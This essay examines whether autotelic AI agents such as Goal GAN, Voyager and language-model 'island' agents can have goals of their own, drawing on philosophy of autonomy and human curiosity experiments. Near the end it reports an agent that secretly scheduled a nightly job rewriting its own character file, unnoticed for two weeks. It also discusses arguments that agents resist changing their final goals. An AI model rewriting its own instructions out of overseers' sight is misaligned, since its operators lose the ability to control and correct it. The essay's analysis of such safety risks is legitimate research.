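In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), Castelfranchi treats autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous *from* something, such as a stimulus or another agent. A delivery robot that picks its own route to an address has executive autonomy, but it has motivational autonomy only if it has goals of its own. In a later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), Castelfranchi calls motivational autonomy "goal autonomy" and regards it as the complete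 form of autonomy.

An agent with goal autonomy can still do what others ask. The 1995 paper's safeguard is "self-interested goal adoption", in which the agent adopts someone else's goal only to serve a goal it already has. For example, a baker adopts a customer's goal of having bread because the baker wants to earn money. Castelfranchi's lecture relaxes this condition. Two agents may cooperate because each needs the other for a goal they share, and an agent may occasionally adopt another's goal without expecting any further advantage. In both accounts, a request becomes the agent's goal only through the agent's own motives.

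A goal-conditioned policy by itself fails this requirement, because whoever sets its input sets its goal. The language-model agent of Nachkov and colleagues does a little better, because it can refine or replace a user's task before starting work.

Checking goals against its own motives does little to protect an agent that is easy to mislead. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a short essay that draws on a book by Conte and Castelfranchi, points out that agents can have false beliefs about their own interests, and that one agent can lead another to adopt a goal that does not serve those interests. Castelfranchi's answer is a "double filter", which gives the agent control over its beliefs as well as its goals. For instance, nobody can change what an agent believes by promising it something. Autonomy of this kind comes in degrees and depends on how good the filters are.

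A fixed drive does not rule out goal autonomy. Castelfranchi lists evolution and motives that an engineer has built in among the possible sources of an agent's goals. But he also lists goals that someone has written directly into the agent, leaving it no real choice. Built-in motives and written-in goals are hard to tell apart in a robot, because a designer writes both before the robot can choose anything.

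*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) divides things into objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object is anything with features and possible actions. It becomes an agent when it serves a goal, even someone else's, so a cup is an agent while it holds a person's coffee and goes back to being an object when nobody needs it. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead it to generate goals. A goal is a state of the world to bring about, whereas a motivation such as greed describes no particular state but can lead to a goal such as robbing a bank.

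By this definition, learning progress is a motivation and stacking three blocks is a goal, so an agent that sets itself the goal of stacking three blocks because it is motivated by learning progress is autonomous. Luck and d'Inverno think autonomy is all-or-nothing, so this agent is fully autonomous.

Luck and d'Inverno defend their definition by arguing that some agents must generate their own goals. The cup gets its goal from the drinker, and if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never start. But the chain could start with the designer. Luck and d'Inverno describe a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation, and they define "achievement" as fixing tyres onto cars, so the engineer has built the order to fix tyres into the robot instead of giving it directly.

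Luck and d'Inverno can reply that the robot does more than follow an order. It stops work to recharge when its power is low and pauses when it is about to overheat, and nobody tells it when to do either. In their later essay *Autonomy*, they accept that the designer has a kind of control. They hold that nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside, but that its designer can constrain it from within by choosing its motivations. This position is consistent, but if a robot can be fully autonomous while its designer chooses its motivations, this sort of autonomy does not settle whether the robot's goals are its own or the designer's.

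### Being able to assess the drive

Philosophers usually require more for autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) starts from Kant's idea that an autonomous agent gives itself the law, and concludes that an agent with a predetermined and unchangeable purpose is not autonomous. Totschnig discusses a model of an agent that sets and maintains its own goals but ranks them by preferences it was given, and argues that these goals are only subordinate because the ranking never changes. Most autotelic agents have this structure, since they did not choose their drive, even if their goals are more than means to it.

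Frankfurt's 1971 account of the will explains what it might be to make a drive one's own without having chosen it. People have desires about their own desires. One drug addict may wish his craving would stop moving him to take the drug, while another is glad of his craving. Frankfurt calls a third addict, who has no view either way, a wanton. A wanton may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but does not care which of his desires he acts on.

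A Goal GAN agent is a wanton with respect to its drive, because nothing in it evaluates its goal selector. The agent compares thousands of goals by their difficulty but never compares difficulty with anything else it might seek. The selector resembles a desire about desires only in that it decides which goal the policy will pursue.

Critics of Frankfurt ask why a desire about a desire should have any special authority, since it is just another desire, which the person might also doubt, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that these further questions no longer arise. He later described this as being satisfied with the desire, meaning that the person has no interest in changing it. A machine could meet that condition too easily, since Goal GAN has no interest in changing its thresholds either. But Frankfurt also required the satisfaction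 to come from a person's appreciation of their own state of mind, and Goal GAN has no representation of its drive.

A language-model agent can at least describe its drive and say that it approves of it. This counts as assessing the drive only if a different conclusion would change what the agent does. Nachkov and colleagues came close to setting up a test of this. Their agent ran in the folder that held its own program, with tools for reading and writing files. When they asked which prompt template "the agent" used, it searched the folder and found the right file, so it could read the instruction to be curious and, in principle, rewrite it. But it failed when asked about itself, and did not seem to connect the program it was reading with its own behaviour. An agent that does not know a drive is its own cannot reject it in Frankfurt's sense, even if it can edit it.

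The agent used a small model, and larger ones may well make the connection. But some argue that even a very capable agent would never reject its drive. Totschnig calls this the finality argument and attributes versions of it to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who write about risks from advanced AI.

1. A rational agent judges every action by its final goal.
2. Replacing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
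3. So a rational agent will not replace its final goal.

People sometimes abandon a cause they have lived for. Defenders of the argument reply that such people never had a single final goal, because evolution and society gave them inconsistent motives, and that engineers can build a machine without that flaw.

Totschnig argues that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world. An agent whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible has to decide whether something still counts as a paper clip once there is no paper left and nobody to use it. Its answer may change as it learns. Technical definitions only postpone the problem, because they rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, nobody today could straightforwardly carry out an instruction that mentions phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed was released in burning.

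Autotelic agents differ in whether they can reinterpret their drive. Voyager can reinterpret the directive in its prompt, but a selector that computes a success rate does not interpret that rate. Reinterpreting a goal still falls short of giving oneself the law, just as a clerk who comes to read an order differently does not become its author.

Totschnig also replies that a general intelligence would understand that goals need justification, and so would adopt only those it considered valid. Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, which is too strong. An agent could know that its drive has no deeper justification and keep following it, because knowing this gives it a reason to stop only if it already cares about justification. Totschnig does show that a capable agent might revise its drive, so the finality argument doesn't rule out goal autonomy. No agent built so far has the general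 understanding that Totschnig's argument requires.

### How the agent came by its drive

Endorsing a motive may not be enough for autonomy if someone else produced the endorsement. The philosopher Alfred Mele makes this point with a story about two academics. Ann works very hard because, after long reflection, she values her work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is equally gifted but prefers a more varied life. Their dean wants more publications and hires brainwashers, who give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight. The next morning, Beth reflects on her new devotion to work and fully endorses it.

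Ann and Beth now have the same desires and the same attitudes towards those desires. If autonomy depends only on an agent's present state, either both are autonomous or neither is. Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous in her devotion to work, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her own values. Frankfurt accepted the opposite conclusion, that what matters is whether people identify with their motives, not where the motives came from.

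The story gives a reason for caution about language models. In experiments by Gilg and colleagues, changing a model's persona reversed its usual preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones. A prompt may be able to change what a model says about its preferences just as easily. If an island agent wrote that it was glad to be curious, this would be weak evidence that it endorsed its curiosity, since the file containing the instruction to be curious could also have produced the gladness.

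Unlike Beth, who had values of her own before the dean interfered, an autotelic robot has no earlier values for its drive to bypass. Goal GAN's thresholds, for example, were in place before its first attempt. Someone who still wants to deny that the drive is the robot's own must therefore argue that ownership requires a history the robot lacks, and not only the absence of manipulation. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza propose such a requirement, that agents must have come to see themselves, on the basis of evidence, as the source of what they do. *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) draws on their work to compare people with AI systems, particularly military ones.

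On this view, a perfect adult copy of Ann built this morning would reason as well as she does, but it could not yet be autonomous because it would have no history. One can reply that the copy would soon acquire a history by questioning and revising the values it started with. A machine could do the same, but only if it could revise its drive.

The artificial agents most like Beth are probably those of Masumori and colleagues. Their initial instruction, that they had no independent goals, was later replaced with one describing them as artificial life. Like Beth, they had no say in the change. But if the first instruction was suppressing an inclination to explore that the model already had, removing that instruction was more like undoing Beth's brainwashing than brainwashing her. To decide which comparison fits, we need to know which motives were the agents' own to begin with, and even the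 model's existing inclinations came from training by other people.

An agent's history can also be evidence that its goals are autonomous, even when it is evidence that its drive is not. The dean in Mele's example wanted a particular result and got it. The MIT researchers gave their island agents a persona, but they did not plan for one of them to take up drawing. That goal probably came from the agent's own experience.

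### Having something at stake

Suppose a designer programs a robot to look for a charger whenever its battery falls below 20%. By Luck and d'Inverno's definition, the robot has a motivation, which they would call hunger. In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argue that a robot like this has no goals of its own, even if it has a body and sensors, because low power is bad only by a standard that the designer chose.

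They think that before anything can matter to a system, it must produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing, and regulate its interactions with its surroundings so that it stays in conditions it can survive. A bacterium does both by continually rebuilding its membrane and swimming towards sugar. The sugar is good for the bacterium, whatever anyone else thinks, because without food it would fall apart. A robot with a flat battery, by contrast, stays intact until someone recharges it.

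The idea comes from a theory of living things called autopoiesis, or self-production. Wheeler's *Autonomy* describes its central claim as being that a self-organising system is autonomous if its processes depend on one another and together maintain the boundary that makes the system a unit and determine which outside disturbances it can undergo while remaining viable.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger takes a stricter view in recent papers, one of which calls AI "algorithmic mimicry". Jaeger argues that living things can set their own intrinsic goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm's target function and environment both come from outside. If Jaeger is right, no improvement in the drive would give an autotelic agent real goals, because a learning-progress formula is just as external as a prompt about curiosity.

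Many human goals seem to have little to do with survival, and some people give up their lives for a cause. Defenders can answer that self-maintenance explains how anything first comes to matter to a creature, and that the creature may later care about other things. But if goals can become independent of survival, defenders need a further reason to think that survival is the only possible starting point. The fact that bacteria have a stake in sugar does not show that only self-maintaining systems can have a stake in anything. Wheeler also notes that we would still need to work out how this technical sense of autonomy relates to the one used in ethics.

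In the work of Masumori and colleagues, agents counted as dead when they ran out of money. They came closer to having something at stake than a robot with a power threshold does, but the researchers wrote the rule that linked money to survival, and the agents did nothing to produce or repair the computers they ran on. Froese and Ziemke allow a system to maintain its identity at some level of description, so their account leaves more room for an artificial agent to qualify than Jaeger's does.

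### Where the agent ends

Whether an agent's goals come from inside it depends on where the agent ends, and researchers can draw that boundary in different places. The clearest example is Agent57, an algorithm that chooses how to weight task reward against a bonus for exploring. Its makers presented the mechanism that chooses the weighting as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues count it as part of the agent, which makes Agent57 autotelic without any change to its code.

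They say that many other systems can become autotelic in the same way. Conversely, if we draw the agent's boundary around the policy in CURIOUS and leave the goal selector outside, CURIOUS becomes an ordinary learner that receives its goals from its surroundings.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this is a general feature of agency. They start from four conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and argue that judging whether a system meets each one requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

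- **A boundary:** someone has to decide what belongs to the system. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one might count as part of the person or not. With a learning algorithm, one can include the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best possible policy may differ depending on the choice.
- **Being the source of its actions:** a bird flaps its own wings, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not act. But whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables the modeller included.
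- **Having a goal:** one can describe a broken thermostat that always heats a room to 20° as having the goal of keeping it at 20°. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
- **Adapting:** a policy that always gives the same response to the same situation is adaptive if any change in its output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the policy itself counts.

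*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* objects that a language model is a fixed rule. An agent like Voyager can be called adaptive if changes in its behaviour count, or fixed if only changes in GPT-4's weights do.

A claim about an agent's autonomy can be objective even though it depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A passenger sitting on a train can be at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the ground, and both are facts. Similarly, Agent57's weighting comes from inside the system only if the system includes the mechanism that picks it. A claim about autonomy is therefore incomplete unless it states where the boundary lies, much as Castelfranchi thinks it is incomplete unless it states whom the agent is autonomous from.

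Some boundaries are better than others, however. If any boundary were acceptable, we could draw one around the robot arm and its engineer together. That combined system writes its own drive, so every machine with an engineer would have goal autonomy. Abel and colleagues describe the choice of a frame as arbitrary but leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible. One candidate, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to prefer the frame that best explains and predicts what the system does. That would favour including a selector that runs alongside the policy and responds to its results, and excluding an engineer who left before training began.

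Moving the line between an agent and its environment matters more for some accounts than others. Luck and d'Inverno ask whether goals come from within the agent, so moving the line can give a system goal autonomy on their account. Frankfurt's verdict stays the same, because putting Agent57's picking mechanism inside the agent does not help the agent assess its drive. On the biological accounts, a living thing produces its own boundary, so an observer has less freedom in drawing it. Abel and colleagues could still answer that someone has to decide which processes count as producing a boundary.

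### Five agents compared

Wherever we draw the agent's boundary, we can ask who supplied each part of the system and which parts change through the agent's own activity. The table shows this for five agents. Any language model that proposes or judges goals is counted as part of the agent.

| Agent | Goal space | Goal generator | Achievement test | Drive | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
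| Goal GAN | Designers | Network trained on the agent's results | Designers | Designers' limits on difficulty | Generator |
| IMAGINE | Partner's words and the designers' grammar | Designers' word-swapping rule | Classifier trained on the partner's descriptions | Designers' selection rule and the partner's choice of what to describe | List of known goals, achievement test |
| OMNI (in Crafter) | Designers | None, as the tasks are on a list | Designers | Designers' progress formula and GPT-3's judgement | Only the results that the drive takes into account |
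| Voyager | Whatever GPT-4 can propose within the prompt's bans | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Designers' prompt, as GPT-4 interprets it | Only the skills and task records that GPT-4 draws on |
| Island agents | Whatever the model can propose | The model | The model and programs it writes | Persona file and the model's trained disposition | Achievement tests, and notes that shape later goals |

None of these agents is known to have changed its drive. The island agents may come closest, through their notes. One advised itself not to waste time on climbing, which shaped what it considered worth doing from then on, rather like an amendment to the persona file. But the advice was a belief about what would succeed, not a decision to value something else, and nothing an agent wrote could alter the model's weights.

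Luck and d'Inverno would probably count four of the five as autonomous. Goal GAN, Voyager and the island agents generate goals because of something that works as a preference, and so does IMAGINE if a rule for picking sentences counts as one. OMNI's agent is doubtful in Crafter, where it only selects tasks from a list, although in the kitchen environment GPT-4 also wrote the tasks. These verdicts depend on drawing the agent's boundary widely enough to include whatever generates its goals. If Voyager is only the player in Minecraft, and GPT-4 is a separate service that assigns its tasks, then Voyager doesn't generate its own goals.

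In Castelfranchi's relational account, Voyager is autonomous from the person who starts the program, because that person does not have to choose any of its tasks, but it is not autonomous from the researchers who banned it from building. The five agents received few requests from other people in the experiments, so it is mostly unknown how well any of them would filter such requests.

None of the five agents has shown goal autonomy on the accounts that require an agent to assess its drive. The first three cannot have it, because they have no means of representing the drive. Voyager's GPT-4 reads its directive before every task but has no way to replace it. The question is still open only for the island agents. In a fair test, researchers would tell an agent that it may rewrite its persona file and that the change will last, then check whether its reasons for keeping or changing the file fit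 its later behavior. The agent's choice would be more informative if it stayed the same when the researchers varied the original persona, since otherwise it might only reflect that persona.

On a historical account, some of the goals are more plausibly the agent's own than the drives are, because the agents played no part in forming any of the drives. Examples of such goals are IMAGINE's attempts to grow plants and the long series of drawings on the island. The biological accounts rule out all five agents, because none of them maintains itself.

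Judging autonomy by degree shows differences that these verdicts leave out. Wheeler discusses a proposal by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden to measure autonomy along three dimensions. The first is how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. The second is how far those mechanisms arose within the agent rather than from an outside design. Flocking, for example, arises among simulated birds that each follow a few simple rules about their neighbours. The third is how far the agent can reflect on the mechanisms and change them.

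Goal GAN does fairly well on the first dimension, since its generator learns from the agent's successes and failures, but it lacks the third entirely. The island agents have some of the first and a little of the third. The agent that tightened its own test for juggling was reflecting on a standard, but only the standard for one goal.

Wheeler thinks that even an agent with a high score on all three would not be fully autonomous unless it also arrived at its own plan for its life and revised that plan with experience. What makes such a plan the agent's own is a difficult question about the self, and perhaps about consciousness. Wheeler notes that many philosophers define the self partly by a governing set of values and higher-order desires, which an autonomous agent can add to as it learns. The island agents carried projects from one hour to the next in their notes, but they judged those projects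 by values that came from a file and a set of weights that people had made.

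## The comparison with human drives and human goals

People don't choose to be curious or to enjoy getting better at things, yet few would say that a climber's wish to reach a summit isn't their own. This suggests a parity argument that the goals an autotelic agent invents can also be its own, even though its drive is fixed.

1. Evolution fixed human drives such as curiosity and the wish for competence.
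2. People's goals are nonetheless their own.
3. No relevant difference separates evolved drives from designed ones.

It follows that a designed drive does not rule out goal autonomy. This does not show that any existing agent has goals of its own, but anyone who denies that an agent does needs a better reason than the fact that someone designed its drive.

### How people choose what to practise

Experiments on free choice suggest that some of the same signals guide people and autotelic agents. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) studied 382 adults who played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, the player chose a family and guessed which of two foods one of its monsters liked. In three families, a rule linked the monsters' looks to their food, and the rules differed in difficulty. In the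 fourth, the food was random. After some practice with each family, players had 250 turns to spend as they wished, for a fixed payment of one dollar. The researchers asked 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all the families for a test, and told the other 186 only how the game worked.

Players who did not expect a test spent 33% of their turns on the easiest family, somewhat more than an even split. Even so, 52 of these 186 players mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test. Those who expected a test spent 37% of their turns on the random family, where they could learn nothing.

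Ten and colleagues then fitted a formula to each player's choices, in which the value of a family was a weighted sum of the player's recent success rate and learning progress. For more than 70% of players, the formula fit better with both measures than with either alone. This is good evidence that people notice their own progress, but weaker evidence that they seek it. The normalised weight on progress averaged only 0.08 without the instruction to learn and 0.06 with it, and the standard deviations were above 0.6, so many players must have tended to avoid families where they were progressing. About 64% of the players who followed progress mastered all three families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought difficulty. But the players' own choices determined which group they were in, so something else about them may explain the difference.

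People can also sense progress before they have succeeded, when the usual measure of learning progress is still zero. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) give the example of a combination lock, where every wrong combination looks like a failure but leaves fewer to try. They call this latent learning progress and tested for it with the potion game that language models later played. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes, so three different failures rule out a quarter of them.

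A formula that combined success rate with latent progress best described about 63% of the 175 students, while one with ordinary learning progress best described about 12%. Students also chose each four-ingredient potion on 19% of turns and each two-ingredient potion on 15%, a small to moderate effect (r = 0.27). Molinaro and colleagues later reported, in a comparison with language models, that the students made the right potion 64% of the time in a surprise test at the end.

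The largest group, 75 students, learned nearly everything, while a group of eight mostly repeated a few potions they could already make. All the students chose from a fixed menu, so the experiment shows how people select goals, not how they invent them. Latent progress is easy to calculate when a potion has 12 possible recipes, but much harder to calculate for a goal such as writing a good novel.

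Progress guides younger children too. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 four-year-olds guess where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children tended to pick characters that were newer to them and offered more progress. But in the card game described in *Building momentum* (2025), players often stuck with the goal they had advanced furthest, even when they could now advance another faster.

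### Whether evolution supplied the drives

These experiments show what guides people's choices, but not where the drives come from. The psychologist Clark Hull thought that only needs such as hunger and pain motivate animals from birth, and that everything else becomes attractive by association with their relief. On this view, a child enjoys exploring because it has led to food or comfort.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reviews evidence that the appeal of exploring does not come only from an association with food. Hungry rats sometimes explored a new space instead of eating, and rats would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Exploring stayed attractive after food stopped following it, whereas an appeal based only on that association should have faded. Children also start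 to explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn the association.

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which also treats some motives as inborn. It proposes three basic psychological needs: competence, relatedness (feeling connected to others) and autonomy (feeling that one acts willingly). *Satisfied and Secured* (2025) notes that the theory assumes these needs are universal, although how people meet them varies with culture and age.

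The need for competence resembles the drives of autotelic agents, and *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) uses such drives to make the concept more precise. The need for autonomy has no counterpart in a learning-progress formula. A robot arm learns the same from a target whether it or an engineer picked the target, whereas people often remember more when they choose for themselves. Zhang, van Lieshout and Bekkering (2026) report in *Autonomy in learning* that this benefit depends on how predictable the results of the choice are.

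"Fixed" is too strong a word for human drives. In the monster game, a few sentences of instruction shifted the average preference from easier families to harder ones, although the average weight on progress hardly changed. *Children seek further challenges when they succeed on difficult tasks* (Rajpal, 2026) describes a Brown University study in which success itself led children to look for harder tasks. The first premise is plausible if it means that evolution gave people some general drives, whose strength varies between people and changes with experience.

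### Children who make things harder for themselves

Children at play set goals that are hard to explain by any drive to learn. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) gave two simple errands to 38 children aged four and five. One was to fetch a pencil, either from a cup or from high on a wall. The other was to fetch stickers from a box at the centre of a spiral path on the floor. Each child did one errand to help the experimenter and the other as a game.

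When helping, 82% of the children took the easy way, but when playing, 66% made the errand harder by jumping for a pencil or following the spiral (an odds ratio of 7). One child went round the spiral five times, at one point putting the stickers back to go round again. The children did not act randomly, since 11 of the 12 who took the long way to the stickers kept to the spiral.

In further experiments, 80 children of the same age looked for a ball or a musical button that was as likely to be in a small search area as in a large one. Nineteen started with the large area when they needed the object for something, compared with 54 when the search was a game, although most of the children could say which area was easier. Three-year-olds showed no reliable difference.

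Chu and Schulz conclude that neither outside rewards nor rewards for learning fully explain human play. They suggest that children enjoy inventing problems because it makes them think. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) adds that even a foolish or impossible goal gives people a structure for coming up with new ideas that they can later use for something else.

The experiments show that children take on needless effort, but they did not measure thinking. The researchers also laid out the spiral and suggested a game, so some children may have done what they thought the adult wanted. If Chu and Schulz are right, designers who build in a drive for learning progress have copied only part of what drives people. An agent with that drive would stop following the spiral once it could do so reliably. The island agent that hopped around a ring of cubes and made a rule against touching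 the ground behaved more like these children.

Evolution may have given children a drive to invent problems, so none of this shows that they invent goals without a drive. The purpose of such a drive is less clear. Knowable Magazine's *The puzzle of play* reports that otters that juggled rocks the most were no better than others at food puzzles that required dexterity, and that kittens raised with plenty of toys did not become especially good hunters. These findings cast doubt on the natural guess that play builds skills.

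### Evolving a reward for a simulated bird

Singh and colleagues used simulations to ask what kind of drive evolution would favour. They kept two things separate. A fitness function F, like reproductive success in nature, scores the agent's whole life. A reward function r guides the agent's learning during that life. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness across the environments the agent might be born into:

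r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life, and E is the average over environments and the possible histories in each. The best reward function does not have to reward fitness directly.

In one simulation, a bird lived for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only on reaching it. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten. The reward at each step was

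β_F × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second part is a simple form of curiosity. It gives 0.5 for repeating an action after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. The researchers searched for the best weights and averaged the results over 200 environments.

| Reward function | Weight on eating (β_F) | Weight on novelty (β_c) | Worms eaten |
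|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, random movement | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating nearly starved. It planned as if food would reappear where it had found food before, and usually got stuck. The most successful bird was rewarded nearly seven times as much for novelty as for eating, so it kept checking all the corridors.

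A second simulation produced something like play. An agent had to open boxes and eat the food inside before the food escaped, but for the first half of its life the boxes were empty. Of the 54,000 reward functions tested, the best one made being hungry less unpleasant when the agent was opening a box. The agent therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty, and was ready when food appeared. Some reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents neglected to eat.

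A drive can therefore serve a purpose best by aiming at something else. The bird's reward function values novelty directly, so the bird does not explore as a means to eating. Similarly, a person solving a crossword is not trying to have more descendants, whatever role curiosity played in evolution. If this gap between drive and purpose leaves room for people to have their own goals, it could do the same for a designed agent, which can have the same gap.

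The gap exists because agents have limits. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do better by aiming directly at having descendants. A designer might likewise have less reason to give a very capable agent a separate curiosity drive. The simulations show only that a taste for novelty can win such a search, not that human curiosity evolved this way. The researchers included novelty among the things the bird could find rewarding because they expected it to help.

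### Are people's goals their own?

The second premise seems obvious because there is an ordinary difference between someone who chooses to take up the violin and someone whose parents force them to play. That difference remains regardless of how human drives arose.

People also need the fixed starting point that Frankfurt described. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) points to a circularity in explaining the choice of goals by their value. If outcomes are valuable only in relation to a goal, their value cannot explain how anyone picks a first goal. An unchosen drive is one way to avoid this circularity. If having such a drive ruled out goal autonomy, people would lack that autonomy too.

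Some philosophers would accept that result. They can reverse the parity argument, claiming that a designed drive rules out goal autonomy and concluding that an evolved drive does too. The original argument cannot refute them, because it assumes that people have goals of their own.

A more serious problem is that the second premise may be true for a reason that does not apply to machines. If people's goals are their own because people can question their drives, the parity argument does not show that an agent has its own goals when it cannot question its drive.

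### Differences that might matter

Evolution has no intentions, whereas a designer usually wants a particular result. This difference in kind does not neatly separate people from machines. The bird's drive came from a search, and language models may also have dispositions that no developer intended. If an engineer had written the same two weights by hand for a second bird, both birds would explore in the same way, so it is hard to see why only one of them could have goals of its own. Mele's example of Beth does not distinguish the two birds either, since neither had earlier values to override. A designer's intentions matter more if the designer stays involved, because a designer can edit a prompt whenever the agent's goals are unwelcome, while evolution can't adjust someone's curiosity overnight.

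People also get many of their goals from their culture. In *Children Understand How Adults' Achievement Goals Drive Actions* (2026), adults chose a tracing exercise for a five-year-old who was not very good at tracing. 68% chose medium difficulty when they wanted the child to learn, and 88% chose the easy version when they wanted the child to do well. Artificial agents may depend on culture even more than people do. IMAGINE gets all its words from its partner, and language models learn from human text.

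Self-determination theory adds that people can adopt someone else's goal as their own in stages. Someone may first follow a rule to avoid punishment, then out of guilt, then because they think it is important, and finally because it fits with their other values. An artificial agent could go through something similar only if it had other values that the new goal could fit or conflict with.

That is one reason it may matter that people have many drives. Curiosity can pull a student towards a new subject while the wish for company pulls them towards the one their friends are taking, and the student has to consider which matters more. This too is a difference of degree. The bird's reward combined eating with novelty, and OMNI combined learning progress with a language model's assessment of what is interesting. The formula that Ten and colleagues fitted to people was also a weighted sum. But adding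 terms to a formula does not make an agent consider anything, because the weights settle every conflict in advance.

Psychological needs may be a difference in kind between humans and autotelic agents, at least for now. *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* says that meeting a psychological need should make people feel better, frustrating it should make them feel worse, and meeting it over a long time should help them function well. A drive for learning progress might pass a version of the third test, since it helps an agent build skills. Nothing suggests that a robot arm's drive passes the first two, because when progress stops, its goal selector just has no goal to favour. An artificial agent could pass them only if it could have well-being. Needs explain why it matters to people whether they satisfy their drives, but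 a goal can be a person's own without meeting a need, as when someone collects bus tickets as a hobby.

The ability to resist or reshape a drive bears most directly on autonomy. Someone can be very curious about a friend's diary and still leave it closed. People can also change what they will want later. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* discusses transformative experiences, which change a person's preferences in ways they may not be able to predict. People often choose to become parents, for example, knowing that it will change what they care about.

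This ability differs from finding a new goal rewarding, which autotelic agents can also do. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), people learned from unfamiliar abstract images that counted as success only because of their current goal, although they learned less well this way. The children on the spiral path likewise changed the rules of an errand, but this does not show that they changed their drive to play.

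An agent that chooses goals by a formula differs from a person in kind, because no part of the agent can overrule the formula. A language-model agent may differ in degree. An island agent could read that it was easily bored and decide to be patient, but no experiment has tested whether such a decision would last. A designer could also add a part that checks the drive against other values and changes it. The designer would have supplied those values, just as evolution and upbringing supplied the values that stop a person from opening the diary.

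## What a designer controls by fixing the drive

An agent that invents its own goals may seem less worrying if its drive never changes. The reassuring argument has three steps.

1. The agent pursues only goals that its drive favours.
2. The designer chose the drive, and the agent cannot change it.
3. So the designer has limited what the agent will do, however varied its goals become.

The conclusion is true of the simplest agents, but mostly because they can represent so few kinds of goals. Every goal that Goal GAN's four-legged robot can represent is a position on the floor, so it can't set itself a dangerous one, and that would remain true if the designers changed the drive. A drive only ranks the goals an agent can represent, so far fewer goals are ruled out once a language model can propose anything that fits in a sentence.

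*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) illustrates how much a fixed criterion leaves open. In its system, language models write reward functions as code, and a new policy trains on each one. A reward function survives only if the policy trained on it beats random behaviour and no other policy in the population scores higher on it. With a simulated cheetah, this rule led to a backward gallop, a low crawl and repeated vertical jumps, none of which the researchers had asked for.

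They then kept the rule and changed the language model. In a card-handling environment, the policies were 62% more diverse with Gemini 4 Argon than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 110% more than with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured each population's diversity against its own reward functions, but the same rule still produced quite different ranges of behaviour.

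*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) separates three things that a designer might hope to control. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agent's incentives are what the resulting agent comes to pursue. The last two can differ. For example, evolution favoured survival and reproduction, but people want food and sex, and use birth control.

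A designer who fixes the drive controls only the agent's explicit incentives. A designer who chooses learning progress as the drive is guessing that an agent which keeps improving will be useful and safe. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not choose the products.

The drive may not stay fixed. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) cites a report about an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. The agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, the file describing its character, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The island agents also had a SOUL.md, which included an instruction not to modify the file, but such an instruction keeps the drive fixed only as long as the agent obeys it.

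### Equally instructive goals with different effects

Suppose a household robot is learning to pick locks. It can practise on a padlock on its workbench or on the neighbour's front door, and its success rate on each has risen from 30% to 50%. The formula measures only learning progress, which is 0.20 on both locks, and has no term for the effect on the neighbour, so the robot is equally likely to choose either.

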